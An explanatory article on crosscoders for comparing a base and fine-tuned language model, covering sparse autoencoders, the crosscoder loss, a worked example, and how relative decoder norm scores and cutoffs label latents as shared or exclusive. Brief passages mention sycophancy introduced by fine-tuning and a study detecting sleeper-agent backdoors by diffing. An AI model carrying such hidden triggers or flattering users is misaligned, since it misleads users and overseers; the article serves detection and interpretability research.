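# Crosscoders for comparing a base and a fine-tuned language model: how decoder norms label latents as shared or exclusive

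## Why compare a fine-tuned model with its base, and what a sparse dictionary is

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internals of two language models, usually a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model only on this task, using a very large body of text. The result is the base model, which will continue any text but has no particular habit of answering questions. Fine-tuning is a later and usually much shorter round of training on selected examples, or on rewards for good answers. Developers use it to turn a base model into a chat model that follows instructions and declines some requests.

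Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Between two layers, the state of the computation at a token is an activation vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. As it passes through the stack, this vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. The vectors halfway up therefore hold the sum of what the lower layers have added, and they are the only input to the upper layers.

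Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. It normally doesn't change the number of layers or the length of the activation vectors. Given the same sentence, a base model and its chat version produce activation vectors of equal length at, say, the thirteenth layer, so a researcher can compare them.

### Reviewing only what changed

Understanding how an entire language model works is a very large job. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between two models may be easier to study. They expect fine-tuning to make limited changes, because pretraining gives a model its general knowledge and most of its mechanisms, and takes far more compute. Those changes still matter a good deal, because fine-tuning makes a model useful as an assistant and often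 introduces problems such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Programmers already review changes to large programs this way, using a diff tool to list the lines that differ from the previous version and then reading those. OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, first proposed doing the same for neural networks in 2018, according to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic research note that introduced crosscoders for this purpose. Olah is also an author of that note. The practice is called model diffing. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a blog post that gives an early outside account, describes the aim as comparing models systematically in terms of high-level concepts, and suggests that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

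Safety is one reason to study fine-tuning in particular. Lindsey and colleagues note that, according to many theoretical arguments about risk, fine-tuned models are more likely to be dangerous, especially those trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety tests also cover only the problems their designers thought of, and a comparison might catch others. For example, Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its previous version might have revealed the sycophancy that appeared in April 2025 before that version was released.

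Minder and colleagues list studies that suggest fine-tuning changes little, since the fine-tuned models stayed close to their base models in their weights and kept much of their internal structure. They add that there is still no conclusive evidence for the common view that fine-tuning mainly repurposes abilities the base model already had.

A diff tool for code also relies on lines, which neural networks don't have. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives billions of small numbers, and subtracting one model's activation vector from the other's gives a few thousand numbers for each token. Neither set of numbers describes the change in terms a person could understand, so the method needs a unit of comparison that people can interpret.

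### Superposition

The simplest candidate for a unit is a single coordinate of the activation vector, or a single neuron. The usual objection is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. When several concepts are present, the network adds their directions, each in proportion to its strength.

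A vector of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent five concepts if their directions are allowed to overlap. Five directions spaced evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is about 0.31 instead of zero, and the readings along the other two are negative. A network can remove this interference by subtracting a small amount from every reading and then setting negative results to zero. But the errors add up when several concepts are present together. If both neighbours of an absent concept are active, its reading is about 0.62, which looks much more like a real signal. The arrangement works if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

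Elhage and colleagues found this behaviour in small networks that they trained to compress synthetic concepts into fewer numbers than there were concepts, and then recover them. When a network had only two dimensions for five concepts that were often active, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the concepts were active less often, the networks represented more of them, along overlapping directions. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in a neural network, but Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far this carries over to large language models.

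### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, researchers can try to recover that set from many examples. To do this, they train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activation vectors of one model. The SAE acts as a dictionary whose entries are called latents. Each latent has a decoder vector, which is its direction, and an activation value, which measures how strongly it is present at a given token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses the following version.

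The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a value for each latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The product eᵢ · x measures how far x extends along a learned encoder vector eᵢ, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. A negative offset keeps the latent switched off unless the match is strong, which is the same filtering as in the example of the five arrows. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the latents that are on:

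x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, often called an L1 penalty, and every active latent adds to it. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger λ makes the SAE use its latents less but increases the reconstruction error.

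The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the activations any sparser. If the penalty counted only fᵢ(x), halving every activation value and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. With the length included, these two changes cancel. In an SAE for a single model, the length of a decoder vector therefore means nothing by itself, and many training recipes fix it at one. Other SAEs have no penalty; a TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the k largest activation values at each token and sets the others to zero.

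Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each of them fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many latents had a readable meaning. For example, one responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest.

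Some researchers now doubt that a learned dictionary is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition, and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do.

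These results concern the neurons inside a layer's MLP block, which processes each token separately. Most crosscoders in this literature operate on the residual stream, whose coordinates have no activation function of their own to make them natural units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, rejects superposition for neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. The results for neurons therefore leave the case for using a dictionary on the residual stream largely intact.

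Neurons do have one clear advantage for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, because they are already paired. Each neuron in the fine-tuned model started out as the neuron in the same position in the base model, whereas the latents of two separately trained SAEs have no such pairing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use this pairing to find the neurons behind behaviours that fine-tuning added.

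### Why two separate dictionaries do not line up

The most direct way to compare two models with SAEs is to train one on each model and look for latents that occur in only one of the dictionaries. One difficulty is that latents have no inherent order. Shuffling them doesn't change what an SAE computes, so latent 500 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 500 in the other. A matching procedure can deal with this by pairing latents whose vectors point in similar directions.

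The more serious difficulty is that many latents in one SAE have no partner in the other, even when both SAEs describe the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data, changing only the random initialization. They matched latents across each pair to maximize average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as common to both SAEs if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, 42% of latents were shared on the small model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents per SAE, and only 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

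At least one of the unmatched latents was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar latent. If a researcher trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version under the conditions of the Llama experiment, about 70% of the latents would have no match even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

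Later evidence suggests that latents are somewhat more stable across runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time. However, their matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder vectors. Their dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

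Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting the latents that reappeared in nearly every run damaged the reconstruction far more than deleting four times as many of the unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and each run divided that region along different directions. An unmatched latent may therefore reflect a different division of the same region. This complicates model comparison, because a concept that fine-tuning has just added could also be rare, and its latent would be hard to tell apart from the unstable ones.

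One remedy is to use a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Connor Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on a base model largely carry over to its fine-tuned versions. Running the base model's SAE on both models shows where the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new context. But a dictionary trained only on the base model is less suited to finding concepts the base model lacks.

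In stage-wise diffing (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*), researchers train an SAE on the base model, then continue training it on the fine-tuned model and its data. Each latent keeps its index, so they can measure how far its direction has turned without first matching latents. Bricken and colleagues tested the method on sleeper agents, models with a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents that had turned the most as related to the hidden behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. The method is prone to false alarms. When the researchers introduced only the sleeper agent's training text and left the hidden behaviour out of the model, 17% of the latents in the corresponding group were flagged. The method also requires two checkpoints of one model and the fine-tuning data, which outsiders often do not have.

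A crosscoder is also a single dictionary, but it learns from the activations of both models at once. It is meant to show which concepts are present in both models and which are in only one.

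## How a crosscoder encodes and reconstructs two models at once

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and record both models' activation vectors at one layer. Fine-tuning normally keeps the base model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so both models receive the same tokens. Each token then gives a pair of vectors, xᵇ from the base model and xᶠ from the fine-tuned model. In Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model that Minder and colleagues studied most closely, each vector has 2,304 numbers.

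Pairing vectors is harder when the models come from different families, because one tokenizer may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) match stretches of text and keep only the vector at the last token of each stretch.

### The encoders, the decoders and the loss

Each latent i has two encoder vectors, eᵢᵇ for the base model and eᵢᶠ for the fine-tuned model, and a single offset bᵢ. The crosscoder encodes a token as an SAE does, but adds up the readings from both models:

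fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᵇ · xᵇ + eᵢᶠ · xᶠ + bᵢ)

The encoder produces one activation value per latent, shared by both models. A latent fires on a token when this value is above zero. Some crosscoders average the readings from the two models instead of adding them, including those of Jiralerspong and Bricken and the standard version described in *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026). Doubling the encoder weights in the averaging version gives the same values as adding, so both versions can compute the same functions.

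Each latent also has two decoder vectors, dᵢᵇ and dᵢᶠ. The crosscoder multiplies both by the same activation value and rebuilds the two models separately:

x̂ᵇ = cᵇ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᵇ

x̂ᶠ = cᶠ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᶠ

Each model has its own constant vector, cᵇ or cᶠ. The reconstruction loss is the sum of the two models' squared errors:

reconstruction loss = ‖xᵇ − x̂ᵇ‖² + ‖xᶠ − x̂ᶠ‖²

Lindsey and colleagues use this form. Minder and colleagues write it with unsquared lengths, each multiplied by one half. As with an SAE, training also needs a sparsity rule. An L1 crosscoder uses a penalty, and a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the largest activation values across a batch of tokens.

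Because the loss adds the two models' reconstruction errors, a model with longer activation vectors has more influence on the result. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale the activations so that both models contribute about equally. They also leave out any vector more than twice the median length in its batch. This mattered most for Qwen3-8B, which produced some vectors ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text.

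### A worked example

Suppose that activation vectors have only two numbers and that the crosscoder has three latents, with both constant vectors at zero.

| Latent | Base encoder | Fine-tuned encoder | Offset | Base decoder | Fine-tuned decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shared | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 2, base-only | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | −0.3 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 3, fine-tuned-only | (0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

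At some token the base model produces xᵇ = (2, 0.2) and the fine-tuned model produces xᶠ = (1, 2). The three activation values are:

f₁ = ReLU(0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2

f₂ = ReLU(1 × 0.2 − 0.3) = ReLU(−0.1) = 0

f₃ = ReLU(−0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) = 1

Half of the shared latent's activation comes from each model. The base-only latent stays off because its offset filters out the weak reading of 0.2. The reconstructions are then:

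x̂ᵇ = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0) = (2, 0)

x̂ᶠ = 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2)

The crosscoder reconstructs the fine-tuned model's vector exactly. In the base model's vector, it reconstructs the second number as 0 instead of 0.2, so the reconstruction loss for this token is 0.2² = 0.04.

Latent 3 has an activation of 1, but it adds nothing to the base reconstruction because its base decoder vector has zero length. A latent's label depends only on its decoder vectors. The example also sets the encoder vectors of latents 2 and 3 to zero for the opposite model, but only to keep the arithmetic short. In a standard crosscoder, part of a fine-tuned-only latent's activation can come from the base model.

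### The same network as one autoencoder

A crosscoder is nearly the same as an ordinary SAE trained on longer vectors, which are made by joining the two models' activation vectors end to end. The token in the example becomes the four-number vector (2, 0.2, 1, 2). Each latent's two encoder vectors are joined in the same way, as are its two decoder vectors, so latent 1 has the encoder vector (0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.3) and the decoder vector (1, 0, 0.8, 0.6).

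The encoder gives latent 1 a value of 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 2, as before. The decoder gives 2 × (1, 0, 0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0, 1, 2), which is the two earlier reconstructions placed end to end. Stacking the vectors gives the same results for any crosscoder, because a dot product of stacked vectors is the sum of the dot products of their parts. The squared reconstruction loss is also the same, because the squared length of a stacked vector is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts.

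The two differ in what they charge for an active latent, as Minder and colleagues show for the L1 version:

L1 crosscoder: fᵢ (‖dᵢᵇ‖ + ‖dᵢᶠ‖)

SAE on stacked vectors: fᵢ √(‖dᵢᵇ‖² + ‖dᵢᶠ‖²)

For latent 3, both formulas give a penalty of 1. For latent 1, whose two decoder vectors each have length 1, the penalty is 4 in the crosscoder and about 2.83 in the stacked SAE. Writing to a second model therefore adds more to the penalty in a crosscoder, which pushes training toward driving one of the two decoder norms to zero.

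Not all published crosscoders include decoder norms in the penalty. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) defines its crosscoder as a single autoencoder on the joined activations of SmolLM2-360M and a fine-tuned version, with 1,920 inputs and 30,720 latents. Its penalty depends only on the latents' activation values, so a latent that writes to both models is penalized no more than one that writes to a single model.

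### What a single activation value assumes

Since a latent has only one activation value, it fires for both models or for neither. Lindsey and colleagues therefore define a concept as shared if it is active on the same data in both models, even if the models represent it along different directions. They contrast this with earlier work by Yun and others, which compared the layers of one model and counted a concept as the same only if its direction stayed the same. In the worked example, the shared latent's two directions are about 37 degrees apart.

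Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found that the two decoder vectors of a shared latent almost always pointed in nearly the same direction. The similarity was very low or negative for a few thousand latents, and they suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way. On Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents in their L1 crosscoder and 61% in their BatchTopK crosscoder.

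The two decoder vectors can also differ in length, but the ratio of their lengths is the same at every token. If a latent's fine-tuned decoder vector is twice as long as its base decoder vector, the latent contributes twice as much to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction as to the base model's wherever it fires. A single latent therefore can't represent a concept that fine-tuning strengthened in some contexts and weakened in others.

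A shared latent works badly when the concept is active in only one model. Suppose that at another token, latent 1's concept has strength 2 in the fine-tuned model and is absent from the base model, so xᶠ = (1.6, 1.2) and xᵇ = (0, 0). The encoders give f₁ = 0 + 1 = 1. The base reconstruction is (1, 0) when it should be (0, 0), and the fine-tuned reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), half of what it should be. Each has a squared error of 1. If such tokens are common, training can reduce the loss by giving each model its own latent for the concept.

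An exclusive latent can stand for a concept that both models have but use on different occasions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed this with artificial data in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They generated activations for two imaginary models from a common pool of concepts and varied how often a concept was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive latents, with a similar number of these latents for each model. Minder and colleagues list the same problem among the limitations of their own work, noting that a crosscoder has no mechanism for distinguishing a concept that fine-tuning created from an old concept that is now active in different places.

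### Which model made a latent fire

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain why running the encoder on one model at a time is an unreliable way to settle this when the models are very similar. They studied small reasoning models, called students, that learn from a teacher model that scores every token they write. Each crosscoder covered three models: the student before this training, the student after it, and the teacher.

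The activation vectors of the two students differed by only 7–12% of their length. If two vectors are almost equal, then

eᵢᵇ · xᵇ + eᵢᶠ · xᶠ ≈ (eᵢᵇ + eᵢᶠ) · xᵇ

and only the sum of the two encoder vectors affects the result. Training settles this sum but has little effect on how it is divided between the two encoders, so the division stays close to its random starting point. When Yu and colleagues fed in one student and left the other student's input empty, this arbitrary part of the reading was as large as the part that training had determined.

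Their remedy, the swap readout, is to put one student's activation vector into both student inputs and leave the teacher's input unchanged. Both student encoders then receive the same vector, so only their sum matters. They repeat this with the other student's vector and compare which latents fire. The readout reconstructed the student's activations as well as the normal joint encoding did, and it also worked for versions of the student that the crosscoder was not trained on.

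This method revealed changes that did not show up in the decoders. The two students' shares of the decoder norm had the same distribution, and neither student had exclusive latents. But about one in ten of the latents active on a token changed with training. In one setting, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, close to the 34% drop in the teacher. However, the firing rates of more than 98% of the frequently used latents changed by less than 20%.

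Another solution is to encode the models separately. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes an earlier design, the universal sparse autoencoder, which encodes each batch using one randomly chosen model and reconstructs all the models' activations from that encoding. Any one model is then enough to compute the latents' activation values.

### Crosscoders over several layers

The two-model crosscoder is one member of a larger family. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders mainly as a way to describe several layers of one model with a single dictionary, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them in this form. With one encoder vector and one decoder vector for each layer l, the equations become:

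fᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ eᵢˡ · xˡ + bᵢ)

x̂ˡ = cˡ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢˡ

A crosscoder trained on one layer of one model is an SAE. Training it on two models instead of two layers gives the crosscoder described above. A crosscoder can also cover several layers of several models. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, so each latent had 30 decoder vectors.

Covering several layers is useful because a concept often stays in the residual stream for much of the stack, and separate SAEs would each learn a latent for it. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, separate SAEs need 13 latents to represent three concepts, while a crosscoder needs three. On an 18-layer model, their crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

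These crosscoders differ in which layers a latent may read and write:

- In an acausal crosscoder, every latent reads from all the layers and writes to all of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses one that covers 17 points inside a small story-writing model.
- In a weakly causal crosscoder, as Lindsey and colleagues tested it, a latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones.
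- A strictly causal crosscoder only predicts what comes after the point it reads. The best-known kind is the cross-layer transcoder, for which *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a software library. Its latents read the input to the MLP block at one layer and help to predict the output of that block and of the MLP blocks above it.

Causal crosscoders suit researchers tracing how a model computes something, because a latent can't use information from layers above the one it reads. A crosscoder for a base model and its fine-tuned version is acausal because neither model's activations feed into the other's.

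### Training one in practice

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the activation vector, and about 680 million weights across its two encoders and two decoders. They trained for two passes over 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of chat conversations.

They initialized the crosscoder's weights identically for the two models and set each decoder to the transpose of its encoder, so that each latent initially reads and writes along the same direction. Every latent therefore starts out perfectly shared, with equal decoder norms, and any gap between the norms develops during training. The two encoders also start out identical, whereas in the crosscoders of Yu and colleagues they started with a random difference.

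The length of the starting vectors was crucial. Minder and colleagues used 0.05 for the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for the BatchTopK crosscoder, and they recommend tuning it for each new case. They needed 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B with BatchTopK. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 0.4. For Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues also began with 1,000 active latents per token and reduced this to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, which helps prevent dead latents.

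They measured the quality of the reconstruction as variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. On held-out text, with about 100 latents active per token, the results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Crosscoder | Starting length | Variance explained, base | Variance explained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.05 | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| BatchTopK | 1.0 | 88.1% | 87.0% |

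Both crosscoders reconstruct the two models' activations about equally well, so neither model dominated the training. But they leave 12–16% of the variation unexplained, and no latent captures a difference between the models that lies in that unexplained part. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unexplained part was larger, at 23% for L1 and 18% for BatchTopK, even with about 200 latents active per token.

Building a crosscoder takes modest compute by the standards of language model research. For Gemma 2 2B, collecting the activations took 8 hours per model on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, and training took 10 hours per crosscoder on the older A100. Minder and colleagues estimate that all the experiments in their paper took about 180 H100-hours, including the tests they ran on the finished crosscoders. They estimate that Llama 3.1 8B required 150–200% more compute. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared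 models of 8 to 20 billion parameters using 131,072 latents. Training each crosscoder took them about 24 hours on one H100, and collecting the activations for each pair of models took another 24 hours on three H100s.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, training a crosscoder over several layers takes as much computation as training a separate SAE for each layer, if each SAE has as many latents as the crosscoder. The same arithmetic applies to two models, so training one crosscoder takes about as much computation as training a separate SAE of that size for each model.

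## The relative decoder norm and the labels drawn from it

After training a crosscoder, researchers sort its latents by comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. When a latent fires, the crosscoder scales each vector by the latent's activation and adds it to the corresponding model's reconstruction. If only the fine-tuned model uses the concept, whatever the latent adds to the base reconstruction is an error, which training can reduce by shortening the base decoder vector. A concept that both models use needs a decoder vector of substantial length in each.

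Least squares gives the length that the vector should end up with. Hold the activation values and all the other latents fixed, and let e be the part of the base model's activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained. Averaging over all tokens, the base decoder vector with the smallest squared error is

dᵢᵇ = mean(fᵢ e) / mean(fᵢ²)

If e is unrelated to the latent's activation and averages to zero, the best decoder vector is zero. Suppose instead that the latent has a value of 1 whenever it fires, and that the concept adds a vector v to the base model's activation on half of those tokens. The best decoder vector is then v/2. It would also be v/2 if the concept added v/2 on all of them. The decoder vector is an average over tokens, so its norm can't distinguish these two cases.

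If the base model lacks a concept, the latent for that concept should have a base decoder norm near zero. But a norm near zero doesn't prove that the base model lacks the concept, because the sparsity penalty can also remove a decoder vector needed for accurate reconstruction.

### Two scores for one comparison

As in an SAE, a decoder norm means little by itself, so only the ratio between a latent's two norms carries information. Researchers use two different scores to express this ratio as a number from 0 to 1. The relative decoder norm is

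Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᶠ‖ / (‖dᵢᵇ‖ + ‖dᵢᶠ‖)

and the relative norm difference is

Δnormᵢ = ½ (1 + (‖dᵢᶠ‖ − ‖dᵢᵇ‖) / max(‖dᵢᵇ‖, ‖dᵢᶠ‖))

Δnorm and R both equal 0.5 when the two norms are the same, 1 when the base norm is zero and 0 when the fine-tuned norm is zero. They are easy to confuse, especially because Minder and colleagues credit Δnorm, and Kassem and colleagues credit R, to the same note by Lindsey and colleagues.

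The scores differ between those three points. Let r be the smaller norm divided by the larger, and suppose the fine-tuned norm is larger. Dividing every norm by the larger one gives R = 1/(1 + r) and Δnorm = ½(1 + 1 − r) = 1 − r/2.

| r (smaller norm ÷ larger norm) | R | Δnorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 0.43 | 0.699 | 0.785 |
| 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.600 |

If the base norm is larger, both scores are 1 minus the value in the table. Δnorm is always further from 0.5 than the other score, by up to about 0.09.

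A cutoff of 0.9 therefore selects different latents on the two scales. On Δnorm, it includes latents whose base norm is at most 20% of their fine-tuned norm, but on R the limit is 11%. A latent with r = 0.15 scores 0.925 on Δnorm and 0.87 on R, so it would count as fine-tuned-only on Δnorm but not on R. For scores of 0.5 and above, the conversion is R = 1/(3 − 2Δnorm).

Papers also differ on which model's exclusive latents score near 1. In the formulas above, as in Minder and colleagues' work, these are the fine-tuned model's latents. Kassem and colleagues define R with the base norm in the numerator, so a score near 1 means base-only. But they look for the latents behind fine-tuned behaviour at the right-hand end of the distribution, where their formula would put the base-only ones, so their plots may use the opposite orientation. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026)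 compares an ordinary ("dense") model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parallel blocks, and uses 1 for dense-only latents. A reader who applies one paper's convention to another can swap the two exclusive labels.

### The first results

Lindsey and colleagues made the first comparison of this kind in October 2024, using their million-latent crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they plotted the relative norms, the latents fell into three clear groups: base-only, shared and fine-tuned-only. The two exclusive groups had between four and five thousand latents each, together about 1% of the dictionary.

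Lindsey and colleagues hoped that the exclusive latents would show what the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, and some did seem to. Several base-only latents represented conversations in which an assistant behaved in ways at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude. One of them fired on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But the researchers had picked these examples by hand, and they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They often found interpretable ones by starting from particular tokens and looking at which latents fired there. They called the results mixed and asked readers to treat them as they would a talk at a lab meeting.

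Connor Kissane and others soon published an open-source replication, *crosscoder model diff replication*, which compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at the middle layer. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chat conversations. Most latents again fell into three groups, with about 225 chat-only latents (1.4% of the dictionary) and about 60 base-only latents (0.4%). In Sonnet, each exclusive group made up 0.4–0.5% of the dictionary.

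The replication found uneven numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, whereas the Sonnet comparison had found nearly equal numbers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then compared a smaller Sonnet-like model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, and again found nearly equal numbers. The exclusive latents they could interpret were also similar across the two models and fired in similar contexts.

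To test whether crosscoders produce this symmetry by themselves, they generated artificial activations with a known number of concepts belonging to each model. The counts of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. Because of this and the lopsided Gemma result, they attributed the symmetry to their own models or training setup. Equal counts are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning removed as many concepts as it added. Some of the exclusive latents could be matching pairs, where both models have much the same concept but use it in different contexts.

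### Where researchers put the cutoffs

Minder and colleagues later counted 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents in the same Gemma dictionary. Since the dictionary is the same, their counts must differ from the replication's because of how the latents were counted. The replication's code computes R, while Minder and colleagues used Δnorm with cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9, which correspond to 0.167 and 0.833 on R.

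If the first count used cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9 on R, it included only latents with r up to 0.11, while the second included those with r up to 0.2. The second count was larger on both sides, as it would be if the first used any cutoffs on R stricter than 0.167 and 0.833. The change of scale is therefore the most likely explanation, although the first figures were also approximate. If so, the number of base-only latents rose by more than half without any change in the models or the crosscoder.

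Published cutoffs are easier to compare after converting them to r:

| Source | Score | Shared | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *crosscoder model diff replication* | R | 0.3–0.7 (r above 0.43) | about 225 and 60 latents, from the outer clusters |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | R | peak near 0.5 | below 0.05 or above 0.95 (r below 0.053) |
| Minder and colleagues | Δnorm | 0.4–0.6 (r of 0.8 or more) | up to 0.1, or 0.9 and above (r up to 0.2) |

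None of these numbers follows from theory. Lindsey and colleagues called the band from 0.3 to 0.7 arbitrary when they used it in a separate experiment, which compared activations before and after an MLP block.

The choice matters for many latents. A latent whose base norm is half its fine-tuned norm has an R of 0.67 and a Δnorm of 0.75. It falls within the replication's band for shared latents, but Minder and colleagues leave it unlabeled. A latent whose base norm is a tenth of its fine-tuned norm is chat-only by the cutoffs of Minder and colleagues but falls short of the 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require.

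Quite a few latents lie between the bands. In the replication's dictionary, Minder and colleagues counted 14,652 shared latents and 1,369 that fitted none of the three labels. These unlabelled latents make up 8% of the dictionary and are nearly four times as numerous as the exclusive ones. Their own L1 crosscoder has 73,728 latents, of which 58,182 fall within the three bands. The remaining 15,546 are 21% of the total, though some may be dead.

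An intermediate score can mean that fine-tuning made a concept stronger, or that the fine-tuned model uses it more often. A researcher who reads only the exclusive latents would miss either change. In a safety check, a concept that doubled in strength could matter as much as a new one.

Some researchers rank the latents instead of using a cutoff. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken took the 500 latents with the highest R as the Llama group and the 500 with the lowest R as the Qwen group. They note that a decoder norm of exactly zero almost never occurs in a standard crosscoder, because training rewards a latent for helping to reconstruct both models. Mean R was 0.888 in the Llama group and 0.165 in the Qwen group. At these means, the shorter decoder vector is about 13% as long as the other for the Llama group and 20% for the Qwen group. At least half of the Qwen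 group would miss the cutoff of 0.167 that Minder and colleagues use, since the group's median R was 0.173.

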